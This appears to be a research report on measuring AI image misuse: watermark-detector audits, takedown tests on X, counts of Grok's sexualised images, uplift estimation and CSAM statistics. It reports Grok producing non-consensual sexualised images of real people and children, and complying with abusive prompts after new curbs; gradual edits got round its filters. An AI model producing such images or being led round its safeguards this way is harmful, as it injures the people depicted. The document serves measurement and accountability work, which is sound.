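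An auditor testing a company's detection tool should submit more than fresh output from that company's generator. She could also submit copies she has posted to social media and downloaded again, since that is where people mostly encounter fakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect their own marks in such copies. She should add genuine photographs and other companies' images to measure false alarms. She also has to record exactly what each tool displays, because users may read "no mark found" as "this is real". The tool cannot establish that, since the image may come from a different generator.

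Soon after the census, California changed its rules by enacting SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the law removes the threshold of a million users, so it covers many more companies. It no longer requires companies to offer users an optional visible label. It also renames the detector a "disclosure verification tool" and lets a company send users to someone else's tool instead of building one.

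The bill's text, hosted by CalMatters (2026), requires that the outside tool can read the company's marks and that users can easily find it from the generator itself. A company that Indicator counted among the seven might therefore comply now without having built anything. A new census would have to look for links inside each product and test whether the linked tool recognises that product's output.

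The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that ignored a single duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which might worry a small developer but would hardly affect Google. SB 1000 also ends any lawsuit filed before it took effect if the new rules allow the conduct, so the August findings have limited value as evidence against the seven companies.

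In the EU, the grace period for generators already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that a provider that fails to mark its output now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No fine or compliance test appears to have followed by 5 December, but only three days had passed. An auditor could now repeat the August tests with the same 13 companies to see what has changed. California's duties for large platforms begin on 1 January 2027, so an audit of labels in December would provide a similar baseline.

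### The audit of takedown on X

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how X responds to requests to remove fake nude pictures of women. They reported some pictures under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity, which also covers sexual deepfakes. They reported others of the same kind through copyright claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a federal law that obliges platforms to remove infringing material promptly.

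The researchers used an image generator to create nude pictures of five women who do not exist. All were white and looked to be in their mid-twenties to mid-thirties, so that differences in race or age could not affect the comparison. Facial-recognition software and reverse image searches found no real person who resembled any of them.

The researchers then set up ten new X accounts with similar names, similar lists of followed accounts and no profile pictures. Each account posted all five pictures with the same three pornographic hashtags, for a total of 50 posts. The researchers waited at least ten days before reporting the posts, which gave X time to find them on its own.

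Five more accounts, named after the invented women, reported the posts separately, 25 through the copyright form and 25 through the form for non-consensual nudity. The messages sent through both forms stated that the sender did not consent to the post and wanted it removed immediately. The researchers then watched the posts for three weeks.

| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
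|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | Not removed |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |
| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |

X never responded to the nudity reports. Its policy called for immediate and permanent suspension of the original posters of such material, but X neither penalized nor messaged the five accounts.

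The difference between the two routes is too large to dismiss as luck, though the effective sample is smaller than 50. X removed all the copyright-reported copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other, so it may have made five decisions instead of 25. Zero removals from the nudity reports would be compatible with a true removal rate as high as 45% if those reports also amounted to five decisions, or 11% if they amounted to 25 independent ones. Even if X made only five decisions per route, the copyright route did better for all five women, which would happen by luck only about 3% of the time if the two routes were equally good.

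Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the law, because X had a legal duty to act on copyright claims but not to enforce its own nudity policy. This is the most plausible explanation, but the two routes also differed in other ways. The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original picture and a formal legal statement. In a preliminary test, X responded to a short copyright message by asking for more information and did not remove the picture. Perhaps moderators trusted the copyright reports more because they contained more detail. X also allows consensual adult nudity, so someone reviewing a nudity report had to judge whether the woman had consented, with little evidence except her word. That could explain some rejections, but it is unlikely to explain why X did not respond for three weeks.

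In two other preliminary tests, a visible watermark on the original picture made no difference to the speed of removal, and reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove another, even when the same account had posted both.

Few victims can rely on the faster route, a copyright claim. A victim usually owns the copyright only in pictures she took herself, and a deepfake is normally someone else's work. Filing a claim also gives her name and address to the person who posted the picture, and she may especially want to keep them from that person.

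Copyright claims may be slower elsewhere, too. A companion study, *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), examined copyright reports about intimate images across many web hosts. The hosts removed only 4% of reported addresses within 48 hours. The sites people reported most often for non-commercial material were small, so an audit of a large platform such as X misses much of the problem.

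### Testing the 48-hour rule

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour rule has given victims in the United States a legal route designed for intimate images. The FTC (2026), which enforces the rule, says it also covers known identical copies. The penalty is $53,088 per violation (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). If legal force explains the results on X, reports under the new law should now succeed where the nudity reports failed.

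Nobody seems to have published such a test by early December 2026. The nearest is Indicator's check of reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms, which it carried out three times between 12 and 19 May. It found some way to report AI-made intimate images on all except Apple's App Store. Bluesky offered this only to users with an account, and none of Snapchat's in-app options mentioned deepfakes. X had added an option that named the Act. The check shows that victims could send a report, but X also had a reporting form in 2024 and ignored all 25 reports.

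Repeating the 2024 study under the new law would be difficult. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* explains that a valid request has to come from the person in the picture or her authorised agent. Nobody could truthfully make such a request for an invented woman, and a platform that ignored it might not have broken the law. Researchers could instead recruit adult volunteers who agree to have a fake nude picture of themselves created, posted and reported. The volunteers would run a real risk that somebody copied the picture before it was removed, which may be too much to ask for a study.

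A safer design would recruit women who are already reporting real images. With their permission, researchers could record when each report went in, when the image disappeared and whether copies remained. This would add no new abusive material, and it would cover small sites and both popular and obscure posts. But the researchers could not control what was posted or assign reports at random, so they would find it harder to explain the differences they found.

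The test should also cover wrongful removal, because a platform that deleted every reported post would pass a test of speed. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the legal protection for good-faith mistakes encourage platforms to remove whatever anyone reports. She fears people will use the law against sex workers, trans people and political speech. Researchers could post harmless pictures of consenting adults, have a colleague report them, and count how many the platform removes. They would need legal advice first, because this means submitting false reports.

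Techdirt calls on platforms to include their handling of these requests in their transparency reports. Figures on requests, removals and response times would cover far more cases than any outside audit. But platforms would be assessing themselves, and the figures would leave out victims who never found the form or gave up before finishing it. The lead researcher on the X audit told Hindi that even when removal works, victims still have to find the images, report them, and start again when copies appear on another site.

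### New accounts and the ethics of test fakes

Auditors usually post from new accounts with few followers, which keeps their fakes from spreading but makes the test less realistic. The posts in the X audit had a median of seven views over three weeks. X might respond faster to a picture with a million views, because it is embarrassing and many people report it, but more slowly if the poster is a paying customer with a large audience. Automated systems might flag new accounts more readily, or moderators might give their posts low priority because so few people see them. Auditors could test the effect of account age by posting from both new accounts and ones they had set up months earlier.

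The invented women were also all young and white. Li and colleagues made them similar so that differences between them would not affect the comparison. They suggest that others test whether X treats reports differently depending on the victim's skin colour or gender.

Posting fake nudes for research raises ethical objections. Li and colleagues' university classified their study as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects, which they see as a sign of how little guidance ethics boards provide on such work. Moderators may have had to look at the pictures without being asked first. The researchers chose X partly because volunteers would have had to review the posts on a site like Reddit. They also acknowledge that developers often train such image generators on sexual pictures of people who never agreed to it, and that a generated face can resemble a real person despite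 checks.

The researchers argue that the harm was small and that they could not have obtained the information any other way. This is a good defence of 50 posts that hardly anyone saw, but it would be weaker for a study that repeated the exercise every month on 20 platforms. Victims and regulators nevertheless need regular testing. Platforms could remove much of the difficulty by letting approved auditors submit test posts that pass through the normal systems but stay hidden from the public. The tests would have to look like ordinary posts to moderators, who might otherwise handle them with unusual care.

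Audits of labelling are easier to justify because they can use images, such as a fake street scene, that harm no particular person. An unlabelled fake can still mislead people who see it, so auditors should avoid depicting realistic news events and should delete their posts afterwards.

### When platforms refuse data to researchers

Test posts show how a platform treats content the auditor already knows about. Researchers need the platform's data to find out how much abusive material is on the platform, or who is advertising the tools that make such material. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to provide public data to qualified researchers who study certain risks to society.

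AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog organisation in Berlin and Zurich, tried to use this right to build a system for finding nudifier apps and the accounts that promote them. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, AlgorithmWatch applied to X in June 2025, and X replied that the application had not shown a connection to the risks named in the law. Other researchers had received the same wording, so it was probably a standard refusal. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later wrote to staff at X, but received no answer.

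Apple and Google shared app store data with AlgorithmWatch fairly readily, and in early tests AlgorithmWatch found few obvious nudifiers in their stores. Meta's official tool came with burdensome conditions, some of which made it harder to report violations. Ranking the companies on this evidence would be a mistake, because companies that share data expose more of their failures to outsiders, while X's failures remain harder to count.

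AlgorithmWatch could still browse X by hand, and it found accounts with hundreds of followers and names that openly referred to nudifying. It reported one post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes, and X replied that the post broke none of its rules. This is a very small audit, but it shows that X sometimes rejects reports of obvious promotion of abuse, in addition to ignoring reports about the images themselves.

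At the end of 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. Marsh considers the fine a positive but hesitant step after such long-running violations. Researchers who want to measure misuse on X without its help have to collect public posts themselves and estimate how many they missed.

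## Counting misuse of Grok on X

Several groups counted misuse of Grok in early 2026, after X users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Grok is the chatbot of X's parent company, xAI, and has its own account on X. Users could reply to a stranger's post and ask Grok to change the picture, and Grok would publish the result in the same thread. Outsiders could count the misuse unusually well because so much of it happened in public. The published rates still range from about 3% to 65%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

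### The surge and X's restrictions

Requests for Grok to undress people increased throughout December 2025, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that on 29 December, Elon Musk announced that users could edit any image on X with one click. Two days later he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (The New York Times, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

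According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), X initially blamed its users, warning on 3 January that those who prompted Grok to make illegal images could lose their accounts, but announced no change to Grok. On 9 January (8 January in The New York Times's account), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The German broadcaster DW reported that on 14 January X said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing "such as bikinis", even for subscribers.

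### Four counts side by side

AI Forensics published the earliest large count in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, and The New York Times published theirs later in January. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, covers February and March.

| Count | Period | Sample | What counted | Classifier and human checks | Share |
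|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud for AI Forensics | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; hand check of 100 images | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | Random 20,000 of 4.6 million images | Photorealistic people in sexual positions or revealing clothing, including swimwear, or images showing sexual fluids | GPT-4.1-mini; hand check of all images of children | 65% |
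| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 Jan | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | Two AI models; hand check of a selection | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb to 27 Mar | 50,041 conversations with a Grok image | Explicit requests for intimate images of a real person that Grok fulfilled | Qwen3.5; one person checked every flagged conversation | 2.94% to 3.05% |

The first three counts agree better than they seem to. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with people in minimal attire showed women, so about 43% of all images showed women in minimal attire, close to The New York Times's 41%. CCDH's 65% also includes men and children, and its definition covers sexual poses as well as clothing. Most of its sample comes from after Musk's post of 31 December, while most of Bouchaud's period falls before it. Classifier errors could also explain part of the gap between Bouchaud's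 53% and CCDH's 65%, since Bouchaud's hand check of 100 images could easily have missed an error of five points. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because with random samples of 20,000 images each figure would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and extrapolated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made were sexualised. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million by applying the 41% share it had found to 4.4 million images.

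These totals do not show how many images were made without the consent of the person pictured. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at the prompts. CCDH's total may therefore include pictures of invented people and pictures that users requested of themselves. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies tagging Grok came from someone other than the original poster. That suggests consent was often absent, but the figure covers every kind of request, including requests to check a fact.

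Some groups tried to count only non-consensual images. The detection company Copyleaks reported about one a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's estimate is equivalent to about 190 sexualised images a minute. The two figures are compatible because Copyleaks used a narrower definition and may have seen only a small part of Grok's output.

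### Why 65% and 3% do not measure a fall

CCDH's 65% and the Delft study's 3% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that X eliminated 95% of the problem. If a user typed a request for an invented model in a swimsuit, CCDH would have counted the picture. The Delft researchers would not, because they counted a conversation only if the user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had produced it. Under their definition, the figure for the January images would have been below 65%, perhaps far below.

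Deleted images also affect the Delft figure. Fontana and colleagues found 51,477 conversations with a Grok image but could not retrieve the images for 1,436 of them, probably because users or X had removed them. Abusive images seem more likely than others to be removed. If all 1,436 conversations were abusive, the rate would be 5.8% instead of 3.05%.

A change in the rate would also not show how the number of abusive images had changed. In late December, at least a quarter of the posts tagging Grok asked for an image, according to Bouchaud. In the Delft sample, only 2.5% of conversations contained an image made by Grok. These figures suggest that people were making far fewer images by February, although they are not strictly comparable because the first counts requests and the second counts results. The amount of abuse could therefore have fallen a lot even if its share of images had stayed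 the same. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell, because they have no comparable sample from before the restrictions.

### The estimate for images of children

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its 20,000, or 0.505%. Grok made about 4.62 million images in the period, which gives an estimate of about 23,300. If p is the share found in a random sample of n images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

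1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Sampling error alone is about 0.1 percentage points in either direction, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41% to 0.60%, or about 19,000 to 28,000 images.

The same sample gives a much more precise estimate for all sexualised images, between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The margin of error is about 1% of that total but 19% of the total for children, because precision depends mainly on how many relevant images the sample contains. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that rarer categories need larger samples. CCDH would have needed a sample of about 300,000 images to reduce the margin for children to 5%.

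CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images is the middle of a range, though some later accounts treat it as a minimum. Vergnolle (2026), for example, writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. CCDH's definition also includes children in swimwear, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of CSAM. The estimate leaves out about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, which CCDH estimated separately.

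The AI Forensics sample shows how much the period and definition can matter. Gemini judged that 2% of those images, about 400, showed someone aged 18 or younger. Most did not show a sexualised child. Bouchaud examined them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. Scaled to 4.62 million images, that would be about 7,000, far below CCDH's range of 19,000 to 28,000. The 7,000 figure should not be used as a rival estimate, because most of Bouchaud's period came before the surge and the count left out boys and sexual poses. But the gap is a reminder that CCDH's range covers only one source of uncertainty.

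### Classifier errors and rare categories

Suppose a classifier catches a share t of the true cases and wrongly flags a share f of everything else. If the true share is p, the share it reports is

tp + f(1 − p).

With t at 95% and f at 1%, a true share of 65% is measured as 62%, a small error, but a true share of 0.5% is measured as about 1.5%, three times too high. This happens for the same reason that most of a detector's alarms can be false when fakes are rare.

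CCDH's classifier had an F1 score of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber, but a good overall score is weak evidence of accuracy in such a rare category. Checking every flagged image of a child by hand was therefore essential. The reviewers kept only images of people who were clearly minors, which probably excluded some older teenagers. They also could not recover images of children that the classifier had missed. If the classifier missed a fifth of them, the estimate would rise to about 29,000.

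In the Delft study, correcting for false positives cut the count by 42%. The classifier flagged 2,643 conversations, or 5.3% of the total. A human annotator reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05%. The other 1,117 were false alarms, even though the classifier had wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the harmless conversations. The same false positive rate would have added less than one percentage point to the measured share in a sample where 65% of images were sexualised.

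Of the 1,526 confirmed requests, 57 came from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding these leaves 1,469, or 2.94%. This is only a rough test of consent, because anyone can claim to be the person pictured, and a user who asks for an image of someone else may have that person's permission.

Researchers can also correct a reported share m using p = (m − f) / (t − f), where t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate, but for rare categories they need to know f very accurately. With the Delft figures and a t of 98%, an f of 2% gives a corrected share of 3.4%, while an f of 3% gives 2.4%. Telling those two values of f apart reliably would take several thousand hand-labelled conversations, so reviewing all 2,643 flags was probably a better use of the annotator's time.

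The number of missed cases is less certain than the Delft study suggests. Fontana and colleagues tested the classifier on 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had not. It caught about 98% of the true cases, and they conclude that it probably missed few. But flagged conversations made up half of the test, compared with about 5% of the full sample. The results are consistent with roughly one miss among the 100 unflagged conversations. If 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were missed cases, there would be another 474, and the rate would rise from 3.05% to 4.0%. Even if the test had found no misses, 3% of unflagged conversations could have been missed cases, which would nearly double the estimate.

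The human labels are uncertain too. Three people labelled the 200 test conversations, and their agreement was substantial, at about 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They disagreed about whether some pictures showed a real person and whether some edits were intimate. Only one person reviewed the 2,643 flags, which was a reasonable way to limit how many people saw disturbing pictures, but another reviewer might have confirmed noticeably more or fewer.

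### Before and after the January restrictions

AI Forensics made the only direct comparison over time. It found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half (25 December to 1 January) to under 10% (13 and 14 January). AI Forensics concludes that X had introduced some safeguards. A fall this large almost certainly reflects a real change, but the comparison leaves some doubt about what changed.

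One possible cause of the fall is the change in who could use the tool. Paying users made 22% of the images before 9 January and nearly all of them afterwards. For this to explain the whole fall, less than 10% of paying users' images would have to have been revealing before the restriction, compared with about 65% of everyone else's. A difference that large seems unlikely. AI Forensics could check by calculating the December rate for paying users alone.

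The timing also makes the block's effect hard to judge. X announced its block on revealing edits on 14 January, when the second sample was almost complete. X may have started blocking requests before the announcement, or users may have lost interest or become more cautious after governments opened investigations. Nobody had a comparison group that could distinguish these explanations.

The restrictions may also have changed the images in ways the measure missed. Conger and colleagues report that Grok afterwards largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A classifier designed to detect underwear and bikinis might not count those. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) explains that estimates from an imperfect classifier depend on assumptions about which of its properties stay stable, and a change in the kind of image could break those assumptions.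 Human labels for a few hundred images from each period would show whether the classifier's errors had changed.

The fall applies only to Grok's account on X. Despite X's restrictions, users could still make images on Grok's own website and app that were far more explicit than those on X, including full nudity. AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. The conversations may not be typical of Grok's use, and no matching sample exists from before the restrictions, so it is unclear from them whether people moved to the website and app from X. In June, WIRED found that Grok's platform was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and xAI removed the links WIRED reported, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI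 Pledge* (2026).

Direct testing seems at first to contradict the fall. Nine reporters tested Grok after the new curbs for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and later for 29 of 43. In 31 of the 45 cases, according to Malwarebytes, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

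Both results can be true because Reuters measured how often abusive requests succeeded, while AI Forensics measured how common revealing images were among everything Grok made. If users made 1,000 requests, 100 of them abusive, and Grok fulfilled 67 of the abusive ones and all the rest, abusive images would be only about 7% of its output, even though two thirds of the abusive requests succeeded. The share of abusive images can therefore be low even when the safeguard is weak, if few people request them.

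### Gradual edits and the people targeted

All the abuse in the Delft sample happened after X announced its block, so the sample also shows what the block failed to stop. Users mostly asked for changes to an existing picture. About 60% of the confirmed conversations involved making clothes more revealing, 54% involved a sexualised change of outfit, and 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. Three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change.

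Only 5.2% involved replacing clothes with a bikini or other swimwear, although bikini edits were the best-known form of the abuse in January and the example X gave when it announced the block. X may have blocked that request more effectively than others, or users may have learned to ask for something else. Fontana and colleagues cannot tell because they have no sample from before the block.

Some requests contained nothing obviously sexual because their meaning depended on an attached picture. Fontana and colleagues recommend that X check the whole conversation, including the original photograph, before Grok publishes an image. This is a sensible response to the gradual edits that red-teamers had found to be a problem in other generators. But the conversations they collected average about three posts, so the study shows much more about which changes users combined than about how many steps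 they took to reach a result.

About 86% of the conversations targeted one person, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The classifier labelled 25% of targets as content creators, 24% as celebrities and 23% as private individuals. These role figures are weak because the classifier assigned the right public role only 52% of the time in a test. Fontana and colleagues consider the private share conservative, since the classifier may have put some private people in other categories. But it could also have labelled lesser-known content creators as private, so the true share could be higher or lower.

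The confirmed cases came from 839 users, but 170 of them made 56% of the requests and nine made 20%. Suspending those nine users could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases, unless they had opened new accounts. X had already limited image generation to paying subscribers, so it should have had payment details to help it recognise returning users.

### X's response and the data it holds

X was also slow to remove what Grok had made. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still available, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. Engadget reported that even after X removed a post, people could still open the image through its direct URL. An auditor who checked only whether posts were gone would therefore have overstated how much X had removed.

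X could answer many of the open questions from its own records, which should include prompts, deleted images and each picture's view count. It refused the Delft researchers' request for data in late 2025. They collected public posts through ten accounts instead, which they acknowledge probably broke X's rules. Other researchers may be unwilling to take that risk, especially since Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026.

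Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that a platform can measure misuse every day. Their employer, Pinterest, estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule, so an image counts for more if more people see it. Pinterest samples more of the content that its software rates as risky, then corrects for this by giving those items less weight, so an image ten times as likely as others to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, this oversampling made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, which helps with CCDH's problem of estimating a rare category from 101 images. An AI model labels the sample, and people check some of its labels.

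X could use this method on Grok's images, but publishing the results would be a separate decision. Pinterest, for example, keeps its rates for sensitive rules confidential. Regulators could press X for such figures in their investigations. Ofcom, Britain's regulator, opened one on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed it as open on 14 October. The European Commission had not decided its case by early December. Vergnolle notes that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law had assessed Grok, and that one classified the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item".

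## Estimating how much AI tools add to misuse

A count of Grok's images measures how much misuse went through one tool, but some of the people who made them would have gone to a nudifier website if Grok had refused. To estimate uplift, the amount of misuse a tool adds, researchers compare the world as it is with one that lacks the tool. To evaluate a safeguard, they compare misuse of the existing tool with misuse of the same tool after the safeguard is added. In both cases they can observe only one of the two situations, so every estimate of uplift depends on assumptions about the other.

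### What an estimate has to include

Suppose N people offend, each commits k offences on average, and each offence does harm h. With the subscript 1 for the world with the tool and 0 for the world without it, uplift is

U = N₁k₁h₁ − N₀k₀h₀.

In a hypothetical country without AI, 1,000 people a year would each make two fake nude pictures with photo-editing software. With AI, 20,000 people make five each, for a total of 100,000 pictures, which is 98,000 more than without it. If the pictures are equally harmful, the raw count of AI-made pictures is a good estimate of the uplift.

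Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 calls pretending to be a relative in trouble. They persuade 2% of people to pay when they use their own voices and 3% when they use cloned voices. Counting the successful frauds that used AI would give 30, but the uplift is only 10, because 20 people would have paid anyway.

To estimate how much an AI tool adds to misuse, researchers need to know what offenders would have used instead, how many more people offend because the tool exists, and how much worse it makes each offence. Knowing what people would use instead matters just as much for evaluating safeguards. If a filter blocks 1,000 users and 600 of them make the same picture elsewhere, it has prevented 400 pictures, although its log shows 1,000 blocked requests.

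### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply this reasoning to open-weight models. They define marginal risk as the extent to which such models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their assessment:

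1. Specify the threat model.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Analyse how hard the new risk is to defend against.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For an open-weight model that can make nude pictures, the threat model might be a student who wants to humiliate a classmate. Without the model, he could try photo-editing software or pay someone to make a fake. The existing defences include school discipline, criminal law and takedown. Evidence of marginal risk would show how many more students make such pictures once the model is available. The fifth step would cover how poorly hash lists detect new images. The assumptions would include whether the student would otherwise use a commercial nudifier, which may itself run on an open-weight model.

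Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including NCII and scams, and found that in most cases past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They argue that researchers disagreed so sharply partly because each had covered different steps of the risk analysis. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that Kapoor and colleagues' six-step framework sets no exact criteria, so two people could complete every step and still disagree about whether the added risk is acceptable.

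The baseline can also change over time. If developers release ten models in turn, and each adds 10% to the misuse that existed just before it, each increase looks small, but misuse ends up at 2.6 times its original level. Comparing misuse after each release with misuse in a fixed year, as well as with misuse just before the release, would show the accumulated change.

Evidence for the fourth step may also arrive too late to affect the release decision, because much of it comes from real misuse. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release. They describe the evidence of marginal risk as weak for several kinds of misuse and ask for more research. The risk could still be large but unmeasured, so a developer who treats weak evidence as proof of safety is misusing the framework.

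### Experiments on viewers

An experiment can compare a deepfake with what a liar would have used instead. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made new deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. They then presented invented political scandals to Americans as video, audio or text and tested whether people believed them. According to a summary of the study, *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, the video deceived 42% of its audience, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The videos worsened opinions of their target, Senator Elizabeth Warren, only slightly more than the other formats did. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* adds that the effect was similar to that of negative campaign ads.

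Someone who can already write a false headline would therefore have gained almost nothing per viewer by making a video. The result doesn't cover how many fakes people make or how many viewers each one reaches, and AI could increase both. It also comes from older technology, as convincing deepfakes were still relatively difficult to produce when Nieman Lab covered the preprint. If a current video deceived 60% of viewers and text still deceived 42%, the uplift per viewer would be 18 percentage points.

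Other researchers ask people to tell fakes from genuine material. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 such studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that accuracy generally clustered around chance. Only 8 of the 34 estimates were clearly above 50%. But Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of participants, and several studies had fewer than ten, so an estimate could easily fail to be clearly above 50% because the study was small. The review is also a weak guide to deepfakes, because 24 of the estimates are for text, 7 for images, 3 for voices and none for video.

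Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies of still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants, in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* Participants told real faces from deepfakes with an average accuracy of 56.1%, which rose to 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection. People therefore do slightly better than guessing, but not well enough for a newsroom to rely on their judgment.

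Detection rates for video depend heavily on how the fake was made. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 18 real clips and 18 AI-generated ones. They recognised as AI-generated 79% of the clips animated from a still image, 49% of those in which AI had extended the edges of a real video, and 43% of those generated from text. They correctly identified 64% of the real clips. The study reports a bias towards assuming that clips were synthetic, but these averages imply that participants called only about 46% of all clips AI-generated. Each method had only six clips, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have changed the ranking.

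Participants in such experiments know that they may see fakes, unlike most people outside a laboratory. Ramos includes a small study of text conversations in which people told beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, while those not told were right 52% of the time. The target of a fraudulent call gets no warning and may be frightened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. This result is more relevant to fraud than Ramos's finding that people detect synthetic voices somewhat better than chance, because a fraudster needs the target to recognise a particular person. However, the study measured whether people recognised a voice, and a target who does may still refuse to send money.

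These experiments also miss harms that don't depend on belief, such as the humiliation that sexual deepfakes cause. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports evidence that politicians can gain support by calling a real scandal fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. So far, the tactic has worked less well against video than against written reports. If better deepfakes make people doubt video as much as text, the uplift will include false claims that genuine recordings are fake, which no test of fake videos would measure.

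### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) publishes some of the most detailed figures on AI-made child sexual abuse material. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives a 14% rise in realistic AI images and videos as the headline figure for 2025. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) used a different IWF figure. The IWF's separate totals for still images and videos show two more trends.

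| Realistic AI-made CSAM | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing any | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Still images | About 7,050 | 4,586 | Down 35% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | About 265 times as many |
| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | Up 14% |

Depending on the figure chosen, a journalist could accurately report that AI abuse material had more than doubled, risen slightly, fallen by a third or increased enormously. The rise in videos is too large to be a result of how they were counted. The IWF's analysts link it to the release of several open-weight video generators in 2025, which offenders adopted immediately. The combined total of images and videos is less informative because it counts a video the same as a single image.

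The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more AI images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, including some of children under two, according to its *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) puts the number at 6,310, 40% more than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's annual figures, but the difference hardly affects the comparison. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) notes that the new count covers only still images, so it is best compared with the stills in the table. At the same pace, the 2026 total would be about 12,600, nearly three times the 2025 total but only 1.8 times the 2024 total.

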